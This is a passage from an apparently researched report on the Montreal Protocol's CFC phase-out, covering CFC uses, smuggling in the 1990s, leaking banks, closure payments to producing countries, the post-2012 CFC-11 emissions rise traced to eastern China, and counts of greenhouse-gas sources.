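The two dozen producers sold CFCs to thousands of businesses, including electronics factories that washed circuit boards with them and repair shops that topped up leaking equipment. That equipment had too many owners to count exactly. In January 1997 the Justice Department estimated that 80 million vehicles built before 1994 were still on American roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*.

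Even the factories that used CFC-113 as a cleaning solvent were scattered. CPEO, an American group that follows military pollution, reported that 29 of the 100 plants with the largest CFC-113 releases in 1989 were weapons plants. Those 29 released 7.35 million pounds, or 29.5 percent of the total for all 100. All 100 plants together therefore released about 11,000 tonnes, less than 5 percent of the CFC-113 that the reporting companies sold worldwide that year.

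The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) has published the reporting companies' sales by use. The sales in its *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and the matching tables for CFC-12, CFC-113 and CFC-114 add up to 964,000 tonnes in 1986, roughly 85 percent of Ferguson and colleagues' estimate of world use.

| Use | 1986 (thousand tonnes) | Share of 1986 | 1993 (thousand tonnes) | Change |
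|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 224 | 23 percent | 206 | −8 percent |
| Spray cans | 224 | 23 percent | 19 | −91 percent |
| CFC-113, nearly all solvent | 197 | 20 percent | 48 | −76 percent |
| Closed-cell foam, mostly insulation | 168 | 17 percent | 114 | −32 percent |
| Open-cell foam, such as cushions | 86 | 9 percent | 12 | −86 percent |
| Other uses, including CFC-114 | 66 | 7 percent | 15 | −77 percent |

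Spray cans had already lost much of their share of CFC use by 1986. According to figures in Bohm's *Controlling refrigerant uses of chlorofluorocarbons*, they accounted for 66 percent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 used in industrial countries in 1974. In 1986 they accounted for 30 percent of the reporting companies' sales of the two gases.

### How a production limit reached the users

The treaty cut the supply of CFCs without setting rules for any of these users. Prices rose, and the users who could most easily manage without CFCs stopped buying them. Spray-can makers had cheap propellants to switch to, and by 1993 they had almost given up CFCs. Repair shops had nothing else to put in an old air conditioner, so CFC use in refrigeration hardly changed. A regulator would have had to know what a substitute cost in every trade to get the same result with separate rules for each use.

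Some governments also restricted spray cans directly, so price was not the only cause. The worldwide decline was smaller than the table shows, because producers outside the reporting group were expanding.

High prices had much less effect on people who already owned equipment. By 1995 the American excise tax had reached $5.35 a pound, or about $160 on a 30-pound cylinder that sold for around $250. Converting an older car to a safer refrigerant cost up to $300. If a car needed two pounds of CFC-12 a year and the price rose to $20 a pound, the owner would spend $40 a year on refills. Recovering the cost of a $300 conversion would take seven and a half years, and the car might be scrapped before then.

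The high price of CFCs also did little to stop people from releasing those they no longer needed. An old kitchen refrigerator might hold 150 grams of CFC-12, worth less than $3 at 1995 prices, and paying a mechanic to pump it out cost more than that. Governments therefore needed direct rules. In 1990 Congress made it illegal to release refrigerant knowingly while servicing or scrapping cooling equipment. EPA then required technicians to pass an exam and to use machines that recover the gas. It could not watch every repair, so it also barred dealers from selling CFC refrigerant to anyone without a certificate. This moved part of the enforcement up the supply chain to a smaller number of businesses.

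It is unclear how well the rules worked. *Protecting HFC use vital for all*, an opinion piece in the trade magazine ACHR News, complained that EPA applied the venting ban inconsistently and did not enforce it among technicians, who had grown complacent. This is weak evidence, though it came from the industry the rules covered. In Europe, the Commission had started with advisory codes of practice for refrigeration, foam and solvent users, which it distributed with the help of European trade associations (European Commission, *Annexes to COM(1985)644*, 1985).

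### How electronics firms replaced CFC-113

Circuit board makers used CFC-113 to wash off flux, the residue that soldering leaves. In October 1989 nine large companies, including AT&T, Boeing, Ford, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection to end the use of CFCs in their operations worldwide. *News focus*, a notice in an air-pollution journal, reported that the EPA would work with the companies under a formal memorandum.

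AT&T was the first American company to set a deadline for phasing out CFCs. The deadline was the end of 1994, and the company finished in 1993. According to *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*, an EPA publication, AT&T switched to water-based sprays and to terpenes, which are solvents made from plant oils. It also sent managers and engineers to Hungary, Japan, Singapore and the Soviet Union to demonstrate the new methods.

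Rivals could share this knowledge because they competed in selling telephones and aircraft, not in washing circuit boards. Each of them would have to replace CFC-113, and suppliers would probably charge less for a new process that many factories used. Military specifications also called for CFC-113, and no company could change them alone. Civilian manufacturers tended to follow these specifications too, according to CPEO, so one customer's requirements were keeping a great many factories on the solvent.

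Sales of CFC-113 by the reporting companies fell from 251,000 tonnes in 1989 to 23,000 in 1995, although governments wrote hardly any rules specifically for solvents. Users switched partly because they all knew that the supply was about to end. Still, the decline suggests that a scattered group of users can change quickly when a few large members pay for the research and have no reason to keep it secret. This is consistent with Olson's theory, because a company as large as AT&T could gain enough from a new process to pay for its development alone.

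### Smuggling in the 1990s

Owners of old cooling equipment kept buying CFC-12 after rich countries stopped making it, and factories elsewhere were still allowed to produce it. Russia had also missed its deadline to stop production. Down To Earth's *The main source of the illegal trade in ozone-gobbling chemicals* reported that the country still had seven CFC factories, with a combined quota of 52,700 tonnes for 1996. Smugglers could buy CFCs abroad for as little as $2 a pound and sell them in the United States for up to ten times as much.

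Most CFC smugglers relied on false paperwork. Developing countries could still import CFCs legally, so a shipment could pass through an American port untaxed if its papers gave a destination in Latin America or the Caribbean. IPS News described cylinders that arrived in Miami tagged for rail transport to New York and export by ship, but went to local warehouses instead. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, traces much of the supply from Russia through brokers in Europe, some of them based in the Estonian port of Tallinn. These brokers often declared new CFCs as recycled, because governments allowed trade in used CFCs to keep old equipment running. In 1995, one British company got a licence to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia, which had no program for recovering used CFCs.

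Estimates of how much was smuggled vary widely. American authorities thought smugglers brought in between 7,500 and 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1994 and 1995, and at least 9,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1996. For Europe, industry analysts estimated 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year, while the Los Angeles Times' *Many Nations Circumventing Ban on CFCs, Environmental Group Says* gives the Environmental Investigation Agency's figure at the time as 6,000 to 10,000 tons. Down To Earth put the world total at about 30,000 tonnes a year. These are all rough guesses, but in all of them smuggling was large compared with what customs officers caught. In the three years to January 1997, American agencies seized about 680 tonnes, less than a tenth of the estimate for 1996 alone.

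Official trade statistics did not help detect illegal CFC imports. CORDIS's *Record low for CFC imports* reported that the European Union imported less than 200 tonnes of CFCs, weighted by ozone depletion potential, in the first half of 1994, the lowest figure since monitoring began. A European group set up to study the illegal trade disbanded in 1996 for lack of evidence, according to *Europe illegal ozone altering substances*, although cheap CFCs and weak demand for equipment conversions pointed to a black market.

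The former CFC producers were more alert to smuggling. DuPont noticed American prices falling below what it believed any legal producer could afford to charge. The Independent reported that ICI and other makers of substitutes, who thought smuggling was costing them millions of pounds in sales, accused European governments of failing to investigate it. Their investment in substitutes gave these firms a commercial reason to watch the market on the regulators' behalf.

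In 1997 a Belgian buyer exposed the first big European smuggling ring after becoming suspicious of "recycled" CFCs from Taifun, a small German company, that arrived in cylinders with Chinese markings. Tests found no impurities, so the gas could not have come from old equipment. Taifun had imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons from China over three years, with papers describing them as a legal substitute. CFC-12 cost $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in Europe as recycled material. Staff of the Environmental Investigation Agency then posed as buyers and found a Chinese trader willing to lower the purity of new CFCs so that they would pass as used.

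Penalties were much heavier in the United States than for Taifun's director, who got a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000. The Department of Justice's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* announced the first indictment under the Clean Air Act, which accused two people of smuggling 100 tons. *Miami Person Pleads Guilty in Smuggling CFCs* (Zagaris, 1996) records that a Miami man extradited from Costa Rica pleaded guilty in 1996 to taking part in smuggling 285 tons. Between 1998 and mid-2003, American courts convicted 119 defendants and imposed a total of 76 years in prison and $40 million in fines.

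In 1997 governments amended the treaty to require every member to license its imports and exports. But by 2006 smuggling had spread throughout the developing world, according to *ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006), which estimated it at 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, or 10 to 20 percent of legal trade. Legal shipments were few enough to check, since the 132 countries that used CFCs without making them each imported an average of 16 containers a year. But many countries did not license exports, and customs departments rarely compared their records. The total CFC imports and exports that governments reported differed by almost 13 percent, so reporting errors could easily hide smuggling on the estimated scale.

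### How much is left in the bank

The bank of CFCs left in equipment keeps leaking long after the factories close. For example, equipment might hold 1,000 tonnes when production stops and lose 5 percent of whatever remains each year.

| Years since production stopped | Still in the bank (tonnes) | Escapes over the next year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 599 | 30 |
| 20 | 358 | 18 |
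| 30 | 215 | 11 |

Real leak rates vary from one use to another, and a shredder can release much of an appliance's remaining gas in minutes.

Scientists have estimated the banks in two ways. The bottom-up method counts equipment and assumes a leak rate for each kind. The top-down method takes all the CFC ever made and subtracts the amount that has escaped, which scientists infer from the amount in the air and how long each gas survives there. Small errors can greatly change the top-down estimate because the bank is a small difference between two large numbers. If factories made 100 units and 90 escaped, the bank is 10 units, but if they made 105, it is 15, which is 50% larger.

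Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone*, found nearly the same effect in real data for CFC-11. Raising reported production by 5 percent increased the top-down estimate of the 2011 bank by about 50 percent. Assumptions about how long CFC-11 survives in the air mattered even more. Assuming a lifetime of 45 years, the estimated bank was empty by 2010, but with an average lifetime of about 63 years it still held nearly a million tonnes.

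They therefore combined the two methods. They started with plausible ranges for production, immediate losses and leak rates, then gave more weight to the combinations that best matched the emissions inferred from the atmosphere. They estimated larger banks of CFC-11 and CFC-12 than recent official assessments had assumed. They also estimated that the world had made about 13 percent more CFC-11 since 1955 than those assessments had counted, give or take about 3 percentage points. The producers had estimated the error in their own figures at little more than 1 percent, although some of the difference may come from factories outside their group. On these estimates, the banks would release another 1.3 million tonnes of CFC-11, mostly from foam, and 0.3 million tonnes of CFC-12 between 2020 and 2100.

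A year later, Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, estimated the lifetimes along with the banks instead of assuming fixed lifetimes. They found shorter lifetimes than the recommended values for all three main CFCs, which means emissions must have been higher to account for the amounts in the air. They also found that emissions from banks were falling faster than total emissions. The 2020 paper had found that banks could explain nearly all recent CFC-12 emissions, but the new one left about 18,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 23,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year unexplained in 2014 to 2016. Other researchers have traced much of the unexplained CFC-11 to illegal production. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) still considered bank emissions highly uncertain. The next full assessment is due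 at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

### Whether to destroy the banks

The 2020 paper estimated that destroying every bank that year would have prevented emissions equivalent to about 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. Chlorine over Antarctica would then return to its 1980 level in 2074 instead of 2080. Destroying the banks in 2000 would have brought the date forward to 2067 and prevented a further 25 billion tonnes. The 2021 revision probably lowers the benefit of acting now, since it implies that the banks are emptying faster. The 2020 paper acknowledged that destroying every bank is unrealistic.

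Whether an item is worth collecting depends on how much CFC it contains and how hard the CFC is to remove. By the paper's conversion rates, a kilogram of CFC-12 warms the climate as much as 10.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a kilogram of CFC-11 as much as 4.7 tonnes. An old refrigerator with 150 grams of CFC-12 in its cooling circuit and 350 grams of CFC-11 in its foam would therefore hold the equivalent of about 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If preventing a tonne is worth $50, destroying the gas is worth up to about $160, before counting any benefit to the ozone layer.

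Collecting a refrigerator on its way to the scrapyard could well cost less than that. Recovering insulation from a building is harder, because workers have to separate it from the walls without breaking it up, and removing it early wastes energy. For discarded foam, the 2020 paper suggested careful burial, since soil can break down some of the gas, whereas shredding releases it. Inside Climate News' *Long Phased-Out Refrigeration and Insulation Chemicals Still Widely in Use* reported that researchers consider bank recovery a low-cost way to limit warming, which seems plausible for appliances but much less certain for buildings.

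The owner of old equipment pays to have its CFCs destroyed and gets almost none of the benefit, even where destruction is cheap. Germany has specialized plants for old refrigerators, yet IIR's *Illegal trade in ODS* reports that a magazine found CFC appliances at two car shredders there and did not think these were isolated cases. While CFC-12 was expensive, technicians had some reason to recover it, but they sold it for reuse in other leaky machines.

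The Montreal Protocol limits only production and trade, and does not prohibit emissions from banks. A duty to destroy banks would apply to anyone with an old refrigerator or an insulated wall. Governments have accepted a similar duty for PCBs, toxic oils found mainly in electrical equipment, but those belong largely to power companies and factories. The Protocol does reward destruction by letting a country subtract what it destroys from its production figure. That credit was useful only to countries that still wanted to make CFCs, so it lost nearly all its value when production ended. The treaty's technical panel has since reported, at governments' request, on managing refrigerants over their whole life (TEAP 2026).

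## CFC production in China, India and Korea

### How production spread

Most of the two dozen original CFC producers were in rich countries. In 1986, 24 industrial countries made about 85 percent of the world's CFCs (908,000 of 1.07 million tonnes), according to TEAP (2019), the Montreal Protocol's technical panel. By 1996 the treaty allowed rich countries to make only 34,000 tonnes, while developing countries made an average of 108,000 tonnes a year from 1995 to 1997.

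The shift made output harder to track. The producers' joint statistics covered about 90 percent of world CFC production in 1990 but only half by 1993, because companies outside the group made so much of what was still being produced.

A new producer needed little secret knowledge. Factories usually feed hydrogen fluoride and carbon tetrachloride, a common chlorine compound, into a heated vessel containing an antimony catalyst. Fluorine replaces one or two of the chlorine atoms, which gives CFC-11 or CFC-12, and a distillation column separates the product. Many combinations of temperature and pressure work about equally well, so a newcomer did not need an exact recipe. The vessel can be ordinary mild steel, although a careless change in conditions can make the mixture corrosive enough to penetrate thick metal in hours. Large plants were harder to run. Two Soviet factories built in the early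 1980s had so many operating problems that in 1984 they ran at a quarter of their capacity.

China's CFC industry included many small factories. Under a plan agreed in 1999, it dismantled CFC equipment at 14 plants with a combined capacity of about 22,600 tonnes a year. DuPont's American allowance for CFC-11 alone had been 32,054 tonnes. The largest of the 14 plants, Shandong Dongyue, could make 5,000 tonnes a year, and half of them could make no more than 1,000 tonnes each. The four largest had 60 percent of the group's capacity, whereas the four largest companies in the American CFC-11 market had 98 percent. Other Chinese plants stayed open, so the national shares were somewhat different, but inspectors in China clearly had far more plants to visit for each tonne of CFCs.

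China's baseline for CFC production, the level from which the treaty measured its cuts, was 47,004 tonnes, more than two-fifths of what all developing countries made. The spread of production therefore reduced concentration among firms much more than among countries. Regulators in China had a harder job than those in the United States, but negotiators still needed agreement from only a few governments to cover most of the output.

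### Why China and India joined

The treaty gave a developing country ten extra years to make its cuts if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. China and India had about two billion people between them, so they could have used about 600,000 tonnes a year within that limit. That exceeds the 454,000-tonne reduction from the industrial countries' first agreed cut, which was half of 908,000 tonnes.

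China joined in 1991, a year after governments agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay for the phase-out in poorer ones. India followed in 1992. Both had stayed out of the original 1987 treaty, which already contained the grace period and the trade restrictions, so the money was probably necessary. But the restrictions were only starting to take effect in those years, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each influenced the decision to join. A country with its own CFC factories could manage without imported CFCs. Losing foreign customers for its refrigerators and air conditioners was a greater threat, since the treaty also provided for a ban on products containing CFCs from countries that stayed out.

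The grace period let factories in developing countries produce CFCs legally until 2010, and some of their output reached the smugglers who supplied Europe and America. It also gave governments little reason to limit production at first, because higher output in the baseline years of 1995 to 1997 meant a higher ceiling later. Developing countries' reported production of CFC-11 peaked in 1997, at 46,000 tonnes, although growing demand for refrigerators and foam could explain that just as well.

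### Paying factories to close

The Multilateral Fund made closure agreements with seven producing countries: Argentina, China, India, Mexico, North Korea, Romania and Venezuela. Each agreement set a schedule of falling production and a yearly payment for meeting it. Independent auditors checked the output and confirmed that workers had dismantled the reactors, distillation towers, storage tanks and control equipment so nobody could use them again. If a country missed a target, the Fund could reduce or withhold the next payment. Each country also agreed not to ask for more money for the same purpose.

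North Korea had the simplest agreement. It promised to close its CFC-113 line in 2001, its CFC-11 and CFC-12 line in 2003 and its carbon tetrachloride plant in 2005. The Fund paid for each closure only after an inspector had verified it.

China signed its main agreement in 1999 and accepted a faster schedule in 2004. The ceilings below are in tonnes weighted by ozone depletion potential.

| Year | Ceiling on all CFC production | Ceiling on CFC-11 used in polyurethane foam |
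|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 25,300 | 11,666 |
| 2005 | 18,750 | 9,646 |
| 2006 | 13,500 | 7,164 |
| 2007 | 9,600 | 3,821 |
| 2008 | 7,400 | 3,553 |
| 2009 | 3,200 | 102 |
| 2010 | 0 | 0 |

China's government divided the national ceiling into quotas for companies. According to the World Bank (2013), which supervised the agreement for the Fund, China closed its capacity to make CFCs and halons nearly three years early.

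India's last agreement, approved in 2008, allowed its producers to make another 690 tonnes of CFCs, mainly for asthma inhalers, but required them to stop production by August 1 of that year. They also had to export 1,228 tonnes by the end of 2009, and India could not import newly made CFCs.

CFC-11 can be made with much the same equipment as HCFC-22, a common refrigerant that remained legal. China and India therefore promised to list their HCFC plants every year and make sure that none switched to CFCs. China introduced penalties for illegal production late, in a December 2008 regulation that provided for confiscating the proceeds and fining the producer several times the value of the sales. The government planned to add prison terms a year later.

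These agreements worked well for factories that the auditors knew about. Auditors could confirm that a reactor in Shandong had been scrapped, but they had no list of the workshops that might later build another.

Russia, which closed its CFC plants around 2000, counted as an industrial country, so it had no grace period and could not get money from the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, supported former communist countries in this position. The GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009) reviews the results. Russia had fewer and larger plants than China. Its seven plants had an average quota of about 7,500 tonnes in 1996, while China's 14 had an average capacity of 1,600 tonnes. Yet Russia missed its deadline by about four years, and China met its own early. Having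 few plants evidently did not make up for the lack of money to close them on time.

### The rise in CFC-11 emissions after 2012

By 2010 reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero, and old foam and equipment should have been releasing a little less of it each year. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that emissions had risen instead. The paper used measurements that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration makes at remote sites around the world. The amount of CFC-11 in the air fell by 0.85 percent a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.4 percent a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

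Scientists can calculate CFC-11 emissions from measurements of how much is in the air because they know roughly how fast the upper atmosphere destroys it. Suppose, in round numbers, that the air holds 5.75 million tonnes and that one part in 57.5, or 100,000 tonnes, is destroyed each year. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes in a year, 55,000 tonnes must have been emitted. If the fall slows to 30,000 tonnes, emissions must have risen to 70,000. Using real data, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 in 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

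The estimate's weak point is its assumption about how much CFC-11 is destroyed. If changes in high-altitude winds had reduced destruction from 100,000 to 93,000 tonnes in the example, emissions would have risen only to 63,000 tonnes, and about half of the apparent increase would disappear. The researchers tested this with detailed models of the atmosphere and found that the true increase might be as much as 50 percent smaller. But reduced destruction could not explain the whole increase. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere, where concentrations are slightly higher than in the south, and after 2012 that gap widened by half. In the models, the gap widened only when emissions rose.

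The obvious innocent explanation, leaks from the bank, would have required the share escaping each year to double in 15 years. If the demolition of old buildings were the cause, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, where builders had used CFC-11 foam earliest, but American emissions were falling. Factories making other chemicals can also produce some CFC-11 by accident, but the researchers expected the amounts to be small and the factories to capture most of it. They concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

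Measurements at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii were also a hint that some CFC-11 emissions were coming from eastern Asia. Air that arrives there in autumn often carries pollution from that region, including HCFC-22 and the solvent dichloromethane. Levels of these two gases had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012.

### How air measurements located the source

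Measurements from Hawaii could not show which country was responsible because Hawaii is too far from Asia. The signal becomes more diffuse the farther it travels, Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Bristol, told Eos. In 2019 he and his colleagues published an analysis of measurements from two stations much closer to the source, one at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and the other on the Japanese island of Hateruma.

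A station like Gosan records a steady background level, with brief peaks when polluted air passes over. For each measurement, a computer model uses weather records to calculate where the air had been and how strongly emissions from each area would have affected the reading. Researchers then look for the pattern of emissions that best reproduces all the peaks.

In a simplified example, emissions come from two provinces, A and B. On Monday the air has crossed only A, and according to the model every 1,000 tonnes a year emitted there raises the reading by 0.5 parts per trillion. The reading is 3 parts per trillion above the background, so A must be emitting 6,000 tonnes a year. On Thursday the air has crossed both provinces, and every 1,000 tonnes a year adds 0.2 parts per trillion if it comes from A and 0.4 if it comes from B. The reading is 2 parts per trillion above the background. A's 6,000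 tonnes account for 1.2 of that, so the other 0.8 comes from B, which must be emitting 2,000 tonnes a year. Real calculations cover many more areas and measurements, and errors in the wind data make the results uncertain.

The two stations recorded a clear change. Rigby's team wrote in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* that emissions had risen mainly in Shandong, Hebei and nearby areas. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more (plus or minus 3,000) in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. The team calculated that this was at least 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide increase. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), a later review by the treaty's scientific panel, put the share at 60 percent, with an uncertainty range of 20 to 100 percent.

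The method cannot measure emissions from places where the wind does not carry air to a station. The two stations covered eastern China, the Korean peninsula and western Japan well, but covered little of the rest of Asia, Africa or South America. The lack of a signal from those regions therefore did not show that they emitted nothing.

### Why foam makers went back to CFC-11

The emissions could be traced to provinces from air measurements, but not to companies. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), which had exposed CFC smugglers in the 1990s, looked for the companies by contacting Chinese suppliers and testing samples bought online. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports that in July 2018, EIA accused 18 companies of selling or using CFC-11 for rigid polyurethane foam, the insulation in walls and refrigerators. CFC-11 makes the bubbles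 in the foam and improves the insulation because it conducts heat poorly. The foam makers had been using HCFC-141b, a less damaging substitute, but its price rose after China began to phase it out in 2013 and tighter fire and energy standards for buildings increased demand for it.

TEAP found this explanation plausible. A factory could return to CFC-11 with only slight changes to its ingredients, and the panel saw an offer to sell the gas for $2,200 a tonne. It judged renewed use in refrigeration unlikely because refrigeration needed very little CFC-11, and renewed use in spray cans and soft foam unlikely because both had cheaper alternatives. Many foam makers buy a ready-mixed liquid and may not know what is in it, so some may have broken the law without realizing it.

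The companies that used CFC-11 were far harder to police than the ones that had legally made it. China had consolidated the production of ozone-depleting chemicals into about 50 companies, which had quotas and frequent inspections. The foam industry consisted of many small and medium-sized businesses, and inspectors had to test the liquid itself to find CFC-11. Because governments limited production in the 1990s, they had not needed to police thousands of users. Once a hidden supplier appeared, the evidence was among the users, and the Chinese authorities had neither the equipment nor the procedures to look for it there.

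### How China responded

China's delegates at first denounced EIA's report as baseless and said its evidence came from unreliable sources. They told other governments they had followed up on 19 companies named by EIA and had found no sign of CFC-11 at nine. Nine more were still under investigation, and one was awaiting test results.

In a national campaign between August and October 2018, Chinese inspectors visited 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in the products of ten, and uncovered two production sites with a combined 29.9 tonnes. In November, China conceded that its system for monitoring these chemicals was "extremely weak". Inspectors used portable detectors in a second national campaign in the summer of 2019. The authorities also set up a hotline that rewarded informants, and clarified that the penalty for producing without a permit covered chemicals that China had already phased out.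 They increased the fines in 2024.

Other governments had limited means of pressuring China. Japan warned that it might be difficult to maintain the level of its contributions to the Multilateral Fund if developing countries were still producing CFCs. In November 2018, the member governments adopted the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*, which expressed serious concern and asked the treaty's panels for further reports. Yang notes that China avoided formal blame and penalties.

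Chipperfield and colleagues found that worldwide emissions fell soon afterwards, from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in 2019, returning to the level of 2008 to 2012. Eastern China's emissions in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014 to 2017 average, which accounted for around 60 percent of the global decline.

The inspections probably caused much of the drop in CFC-11 emissions, but emissions of two related chemicals fell earlier. Factories often make some CFC-12 along with CFC-11, and they need carbon tetrachloride for both. Eastern China's emissions of CFC-12 fell suddenly in about 2016, and its emissions of carbon tetrachloride fell in about 2017, before the first scientific paper or EIA's accusations appeared. Some producers may already have been cutting back, perhaps because of local enforcement or a change in the price of HCFC-141b. Still, worldwide CFC-11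 emissions fell sharply only after the publicity.

The temporary rise did little lasting harm to the ozone layer. The panel estimated that the rise would delay global recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years and recovery over Antarctica by 0.5 to 3.1 years. If emissions had stayed high for decades, the delay would have been much longer.

### What nobody has explained

The factories that made most of the CFC-11 are still unknown. Rigid foam traps most of its gas, so emissions were only a fraction of production. TEAP estimated that for every 1,000 tonnes that escape during foam making, at least 3,000 tonnes stay in the foam. At that rate, 13,000 tonnes of extra emissions imply production of about 52,000 tonnes. TEAP's own modelling gave 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year from 2012 onwards. Even the low end is three times the 13,100 tonnes of CFC-11 that China's agreement allowed the country to use in 2004,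 and the high end is well above the most that all developing countries together ever reported making in a year.

The authorities found three small, hidden production sites in their campaigns. The 29.9 tonnes at the first two may have been stock on hand, so the figure is not directly comparable with a year's output. But making 50,000 tonnes a year would have taken about 30 plants the size of those that China closed after 1999. TEAP doubted that tiny workshops alone could have supplied so much and thought that converted HCFC-22 or HFC-32 plants were technically more capable of it. However, it also thought that the monitoring of HCFC-22 plants in China made conversion unlikely there. Both explanations are hard to reconcile with the search results, since inspectors should have found a few big plants easily and more than three sites if there were dozens of small ones.

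Production may have been smaller than the panel thought. If wind changes exaggerated the increase by half, the same arithmetic gives about 26,000 tonnes a year, which would still be a substantial industry.

The return to earlier emission levels does not prove that illegal production has ended, either. Emissions had already stopped falling between 2002 and 2012, when the shrinking bank should have brought them down. Chipperfield and colleagues calculated that emissions in 2019 were still 1,000 to 50,000 tonnes higher than the 2010 bank would have produced. For the same reason, their estimate of total unexpected emissions up to 2019 ranges from 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes. Some of the new CFC-11 has also been added to the bank, which they estimate grew by up to 112,000 tonnes in eastern China. In a briefing to member governments, EIA (2021) complained that the scale of the emissions and the size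 of the bank were still unknown.

More monitoring stations would narrow the uncertainty. In 2024 governments approved $400,000 to assess possible sites in regions that the existing networks cover poorly. By 2026 officials had identified suitable places and started informal talks with the countries concerned, according to a progress report from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. Governments have so far spent far less on detecting unknown factories than on closing known ones. For comparison with the $400,000, the technical panel estimates that the Multilateral Fund will need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029.

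### Leaks from legal chemical production

Some emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals do not breach the treaty. Its production limits exempt feedstock, a chemical that a factory uses up in making another one, on the assumption that almost none of it escapes. TEAP reported that a modern, tightly run factory can keep losses to 0.05 percent, while a small, poorly run one may lose 5 percent. For every 100,000 tonnes of feedstock, the first would lose 50 tonnes and the second 5,000.

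Such leaks cannot explain the CFC-11 episode, because industry has no significant known use for CFC-11 as feedstock. Carbon tetrachloride, which also damages the ozone layer, is a much larger source. Chemical companies still use it legally to make pesticides, solvents and refrigerants. World emissions are about 50,000 tonnes a year. They had been falling before 2010 but did not decline significantly between 2010 and 2019. Even among legal uses, losses range from about 0.3 percent in making the solvent perchloroethylene to 4.8 percent in making one pesticide ingredient.

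Plants that make dichloromethane and chloroform unavoidably produce carbon tetrachloride as well, which they then have to sell, convert or destroy. After meeting demand from existing local customers, those plants could have supplied up to 305,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride in 2016. Making the illegal CFC-11 would have required between 45,000 and 120,000 tonnes a year.

Because CFC-11 is made from carbon tetrachloride, regulators can also look for producers by tracking that chemical. A small reactor is easy to hide, but making CFC-11 on a large scale takes tens of thousands of tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, which has to come from a chemical plant or through a port. When China began building its monitoring network after 2018, it started with carbon tetrachloride, one step up the supply chain from the CFC-11 producers it had failed to find.

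## How many sources greenhouse gases have

Fossil fuels have suppliers, as CFCs did, and the fossil fuel suppliers number in the thousands. Their share of greenhouse gas emissions depends on the gas and the sector.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, estimated world greenhouse gas emissions in 2019 at about 59 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry made up 64 percent of the total, carbon dioxide from land clearing 11 percent, methane 18 percent, nitrous oxide 4 percent and fluorinated gases 2 percent.

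| Sector | Share of world emissions, 2019 | Typical sources |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | 34 percent | Power stations, mines, wells |
| Industry | 24 percent | Steel, cement and chemical plants |
| Farming, forestry and land clearing | 22 percent | Herds, fields, forest |
| Transport | 15 percent | Cars, trucks, ships, aircraft |
| Fuel burned in buildings | 6 percent | Boilers and stoves |

More than half of all emissions come from sectors dominated by large plants. In transport and buildings, the sources are small but burn fuel from large suppliers. Only farming and land clearing are scattered among many small operators at every stage of the supply chain.

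Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, counted American sources of greenhouse gases at several levels, using figures mostly for 2006 to 2008.

| Layer | Number in the United States |
|---|---|
| Coal mines | 1,438 |
| Natural gas wells | almost 450,000 |
| Large natural gas processing plants | 530 |
| Places where gas can cross the border | 55 |
| Oil refineries | 146 |
| Coal-burning generating units | 1,470 |
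| Cement plants | 116 |
| Steel mills | 23 |
| Landfills in operation | about 1,800 |
| Registered motor vehicles | 247 million |

The stage of the supply chain with the fewest sources differs by fuel. Coal has few mines and few major users, since power stations burn 93 percent of it. The number of mines has since fallen by more than half, as power companies have switched to gas. Oil has the fewest sources at the refinery stage. Gas comes from a huge number of wells, but the 500 largest operators account for more than 93 percent of production.

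The number of sources of oil emissions depends greatly on whether one counts refineries or cars. Petroleum caused 34 percent of American emissions in 2006, or about 2.4 billion tonnes. That was about 16 million tonnes per refinery, whereas the average car emitted about 5 tonnes.

### The companies that extract the fuel

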